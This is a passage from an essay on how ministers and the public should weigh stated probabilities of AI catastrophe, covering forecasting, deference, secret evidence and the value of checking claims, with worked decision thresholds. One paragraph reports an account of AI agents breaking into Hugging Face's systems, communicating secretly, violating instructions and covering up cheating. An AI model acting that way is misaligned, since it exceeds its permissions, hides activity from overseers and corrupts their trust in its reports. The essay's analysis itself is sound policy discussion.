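Molly Hickman, who works for Metaculus and so has a professional stake in forecasting, replied a few weeks later in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024). She argues that people who refuse to give numbers still make forecasts, using words like "negligible" that others interpret very differently.

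She imagines a sceptic who puts the risk of extinction at one in a million and a worried person who puts it at 10%. They then learn that an AI-enabled cyberattack has shut down the US power grid for a day. The sceptic, who gave this a 1% chance, raises their estimate to one in a thousand. The worried person, who gave it an 80% chance, raises theirs only to 10.2%. Before the attack, they disagreed about how likely it was as well as about the risk of extinction.

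The sceptic's numbers are not quite consistent. A 1% chance of moving to one in a thousand already contributes one in 100,000 to his estimate, ten times the total he started with. To be consistent, he could give the attack at most a 0.1% chance. But this error rather supports Hickman's point, because nobody could have caught it if she had written "remote", "unlikely" and "worrying".

Hickman also describes Metaculus's forecasts of Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Its forecasters gave an invasion before 2023 a 34% chance on 15 December 2021, 45% on 28 January and 70% on 11 February, while news outlets were still publishing articles saying Russia probably wouldn't invade. The invasion began on 24 February. The numbers helped people follow a changing risk, but readers also learned within ten weeks whether to trust the forecasters. They will have no such opportunity with extinction.

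Aryeh Englander raised a different objection in a comment on Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, then called AI Snake Oil. He asked how, if forecasts are so unreliable, they can be confident that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase the risk of extinction. They could answer that it's sometimes easier to tell whether a measure helps than how large the danger is. We know that seat belts make driving safer without knowing anyone's exact risk. They argue along these lines in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight Institute, 2025), saying that restrictions would leave a few companies in control of powerful AI, so that a single failure or leak could do enormous damage. But this too is a prediction about an unprecedented situation, with no reference class, tested theory or track record to support it.

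Uncertainty doesn't automatically favour restrictions either. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) suggests that more drastic steps may be needed because we are so badly placed to identify and measure the risks. That depends on whether those steps would work. If we can't tell whether a restriction would help or harm, our ignorance isn't a reason to impose it.

Some critics go further than Narayanan and Kapoor. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of arguments about AI risk, includes speakers who hold that a probability is valid only if the event has happened before and its mechanism is known, so nobody can validly assign a probability to AI doom. If they are right, LeCun's "effectively zero" is as invalid as Yampolskiy's 99%. Narayanan and Kapoor largely accept that unique events can have probabilities, but say they object to the evidence behind these estimates.

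Narayanan and Kapoor's premises about reference classes and theory largely hold, so a minister shouldn't treat 10% as if an actuary had calculated it. But this makes the probability uncertain rather than low. One reader of AI as Normal Technology asked people to imagine that many national-security experts put the chance of Russia using nuclear weapons in 2025 at around 5%. No sensible government would ignore those experts just because they had no validated model. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that such experts would point to things like troop movements and intercepted orders. That reply is fair, but it only requires experts to give reasons a minister can examine, which is a much weaker demand than a validated method.

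The principle about legitimacy also holds if it is read as requiring governments to give reasons. A government that restricts what people can build owes them an explanation they could accept. But if it lets a company risk everyone's life, it owes the rest of the public an explanation too.

### Trusting the speaker or weighing the argument

A listener can defer to Hubinger, as a patient defers to a surgeon, and adopt a probability close to his because he knows more than she does. Or she can ask why he believes his number and judge the reasons for herself.

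A listener who defers to a speaker's probability of AI catastrophe needs him to be both sincere and competent. Suppose she is 80% sure that he is reporting what he believes and 50% sure that his judgment about AI is good. If these are independent, she should be only 40% sure that she can trust his number. Bets, resignations and published records can make her more confident that he is sincere, but most of them give her little reason to be more confident in his judgment.

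If she assesses his reasons, his sincerity matters much less. Carlsmith's 13.5% for very harmful power-seeking by AI relied on a 40% chance that safe systems would be much harder to build than dangerous ones. A listener who accepts his other steps but thinks this one deserves only 10% gets

0.65 × 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.65 ≈ 3.4%

She can do this without asking whether Carlsmith believes his numbers. The 13.5% is mainly a summary of his argument, and the quality of the argument doesn't depend on his honesty.

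Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* recommends something similar. Its two writers, who claim no special knowledge of AI, want people to examine the pathways to disaster, the assumptions and the mathematics behind precise-looking claims. They discuss an incident in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The agents communicated secretly, violated their instructions and covered up cheating. The writers see little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition, but still find the agents' capabilities worrying. Readers can check this account against the published facts, whatever they think of the writers' motives.

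In practice, most listeners have to assess part of the argument themselves and defer to someone else on the rest. A minister may be able to follow Carlsmith's multiplication but have no idea how hard it is to build a safe AI system, so she will have to defer to someone about the 40%. The speaker's sincerity matters a little even when she assesses the argument herself, because a dishonest speaker may leave out the best objections, though she can easily find those by reading his opponents.

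### When the evidence is secret

Listeners can't assess reasons they aren't allowed to see. Encode quotes Helen Toner, interim executive director of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, as warning that extra barriers to releasing models would give companies more time with advanced models that outsiders can't examine. She thinks many of the most concerning risks come from how companies use these models internally.

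Suppose a secret test at Maya's company raised her estimate from 10% to 15%, and her employer won't let her describe the test. The minister has studied the public arguments and puts the risk at 4%. The minister shouldn't simply adopt Maya's 15%, because Maya reached most of it by interpreting the public evidence differently.

But Maya can reveal how strong she thinks the secret evidence is without revealing what it shows. Moving from 10% to 15% raises the odds of extinction from 1:9 to 3:17, a factor of about 1.6. If the minister fully trusted Maya's reading of the test, she could multiply her own odds by the same factor, raising her probability from 4% to about 6.2%. If the minister thought there was a 50% chance that Maya was honest and had read the test correctly, and that otherwise the report was uninformative, she would end up at about 5%.

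Maya's sincerity and competence both matter here, but only for the part of her estimate that rests on the secret test. The minister would do better to send an inspector to see the results than to ask Maya to prove her sincerity by giving up her shares. An inspector could find that Maya had honestly misunderstood the test, which giving up her shares would not reveal.

The same goes for an executive who says his company's unpublished tests have lowered his estimate to 1%. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a think tank on law and AI, says companies' voluntary reports haven't been enough. He wants mandatory reporting of incidents, powers to investigate the serious ones, and more visibility into how companies use AI internally. Such rules would let a government check both alarming and reassuring claims, but they wouldn't settle how much a worrying test should raise anyone's probability of extinction.

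### When would checking change a decision?

Suppose the minister is considering a safety measure that costs 2 units and would remove a tenth of the risk of a loss of 1,000 units. If the probability of the loss is p, the measure is worth taking when

0.1 × p × 1,000 > 2

which means when p is above 2%.

Suppose she would adopt a speaker's credence as her own if she knew it. He says 10%, but she suspects he is exaggerating or being polite, and thinks his real credence could be anywhere from 3% to 20%. At 3% the measure saves 3 units for a cost of 2, and at 20% it saves 20. She should take it in either case, so learning his real credence would not help her decide. Likewise, if a sceptic says 0.1% but might really believe anything from 0.01% to 1%, she should reject the measure across that whole range.

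Now suppose his real credence could be anywhere from 1% to 3%. The measure would lose her 1 unit if it were 1% and gain her 1 unit if it were 3%. If only those two values were possible, and equally likely, she would expect to break even by acting without a check. A perfect check would let her act only at 3%, for an expected gain of half a unit, so the check would be worth half a unit to her.

How much a check is worth depends on the measure as well as the speaker, as three invented measures against the same loss show:

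| Measure | Cost | Share of the risk it removes | Worth taking above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies must report incidents | 0.02 | 1% | 0.2% |
| The safety measure above | 2 | 10% | 2% |
| A long halt to AI development | 50 | 50% | 10% |

The superforecasters' median of 0.38% would justify only the reporting rule. The AI experts' 3% would also justify the safety measure, and Hubinger's "above 10%" would justify all three. A minister deciding whether to require reports therefore doesn't need to know which estimate is right, but a minister considering a halt does, because only Hubinger's would justify one.

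This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's advice that governments prefer policies that suit a range of estimates and help even if the risk is negligible. Their examples include transparency rules and whistleblower protection in *AI as Normal Technology*, and better screening of synthetic DNA orders in the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026). In the 2026 essay, they also accept that precaution is sometimes warranted, but they demand a stronger justification when it burdens people who wouldn't cause the harm or bypasses the normal lawmaking process. The table gives another reason to demand more justification for expensive measures, since they depend more on a number that nobody can verify. But if the risk is 15%, cheap measures alone would leave most of it in place.

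The size of the loss can matter more than the probability. If someone counts all the people who might ever live and puts the loss at a million units, the safety measure is worth taking when the probability of catastrophe is above 0.002%. If the loss is infinite, any probability above zero is enough, whether the speaker means 10% or one in a billion. Narayanan and Kapoor rightly object to this reasoning, which they compare to Pascal's argument for believing in God. But a threshold of 2% doesn't depend on it, and people insure their homes against smaller risks.

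The measure's effect is also uncertain, and the minister might learn more by studying that than by assessing the speaker. As one reader of AI as Normal Technology points out, policymakers need to know what difference an intervention would make, which p(doom) doesn't measure. If the safety measure removed a fiftieth of the risk instead of a tenth, the threshold would rise from 2% to 10%. If it raised the risk, as Narayanan and Kapoor fear restrictions might, a higher p(doom) would be a stronger reason to reject it.

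*The basic argument for AI safety* uses a simpler threshold. It argues that if there is even a 1% chance that people will, within a decade, develop technology that humanity might not survive, that is a credible near-term risk and warrants urgent investigation and investment in precautions. A commenter replied that plenty of people already work on AI risk. If so, further investment might achieve less, and a higher probability would be needed to justify it.

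### A sincere belief is still only evidence

So far the minister has treated the speaker's credence as the right probability. Even if she were certain that Hubinger believes 10%, she would still have to decide how much to change her own estimate.

One rough way to do this is to average her estimate with his, weighting his by how much she trusts his judgment. If she starts at 1% and gives his 10% a weight of one fifth, she gets 2.8%, enough to justify the safety measure. With a weight of one tenth, she gets 1.9% and should reject it.

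Giving his number only partial weight also changes when a check is useful. With a weight of one fifth, his real credence would have to be above 6% to bring her above 2%. If it could be anywhere from 3% to 20%, a check might now settle whether she ends up above 2%. The same check was useless when she planned to adopt his number outright, because every value in that range is above 2%. But the check would be only as useful as her choice of weight, and she can't learn the right weight from a test of sincerity.

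The listener should also consider how the researcher came to hold the belief. A company known for worrying about AI will tend to hire people who already worry, so she should expect one of its safety researchers to sincerely put the risk of catastrophe at roughly 10%, whether the true risk is high or low. The researcher may have excellent reasons, but she would have to hear them to know.

Hearing the same number from more people may not help much either. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 AI models from 33 developers answered a question from the AI Impacts survey. Their median answer was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of their estimates fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, although human respondents' answers had ranged from 0% to 100%. The models were probably echoing published surveys and other training data, so their answers should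 not be counted as 241 independent opinions. People read those surveys too, and if ten commentators say 10% because they all saw the same headline, a listener should count them as roughly one source, even if they are all sincere.

### What it costs to demand verification

If listeners took a stated probability seriously only after the speaker proved he meant it, they would dismiss some honest people. A junior researcher with no savings can't afford to give up $2 million in shares, and an employee bound by a confidentiality agreement can't publish the reasons for her latest revision. The public would be left mainly with estimates from the rich and from people who have already resigned.

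Demanding forecasts that can be checked also draws attention towards questions that can be settled soon, even if they matter less. When Narayanan and Kapoor wrote their essay, more than 1,300 Metaculus forecasters had together given a 96% chance that AI would reach parity with humans before 2040. The pair agreed with the forecast but thought it meant little for policy, because the question defined parity by performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Exam results are easy to check, but they don't show whether AI can replace workers, let alone whether humans will keep control of it.

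Checking also takes time, and opponents of a policy can always ask for one more check. *Radical Optionality* argues that governments need years to build the institutions to govern transformative AI, so society can't wait until the technology exists. Delay also reduces protection in the minister's decision. Suppose the danger is spread evenly over ten years and the safety measure helps only once it is in force. At a credence of 10%, she loses 1 unit of protection for each year she waits to check a number that may not affect what she does. Even when the credence might be 1% or 3%, a year's delay reduces the value of a perfect check from 0.5 to 0.35 units, and a delay of three years and four months reduces it to zero.

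### What it costs not to

If listeners never ask for verification, speakers can exaggerate without penalty. Suppose the true risk is 1% and a campaigner persuades the minister that it's 10%. The minister then buys the safety measure, spending 2 units to save 1. The mistake would be much larger if she imposed the long halt, spending 50 units to save 5.

False reassurance can do just as much harm. If the true risk is 20% and an executive convinces her that it's 0.1%, she rejects the safety measure, which would have gained her 18 units. She also rejects the halt, which would have gained her 50.

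Narayanan and Kapoor write in a footnote that the burden of evidence falls on people with high estimates, because they are the ones who want to restrict freedom. That is reasonable when deciding who must justify a ban. But a low estimate can also lead a government to let a company impose a risk on people who never agreed to it. It would therefore be odd to require an explanation for a campaigner's 10% but not for an executive's 0.1%.

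If nobody checks the number, people can also choose one that suits their friends, such as a high p(doom) to show commitment or a dismissive zero to show good sense. A listener can discourage this, without knowing what speakers privately think, by asking them which steps produced the number and what would change it. Someone who picked up 10% from colleagues will struggle to answer, even if he has come to believe it.
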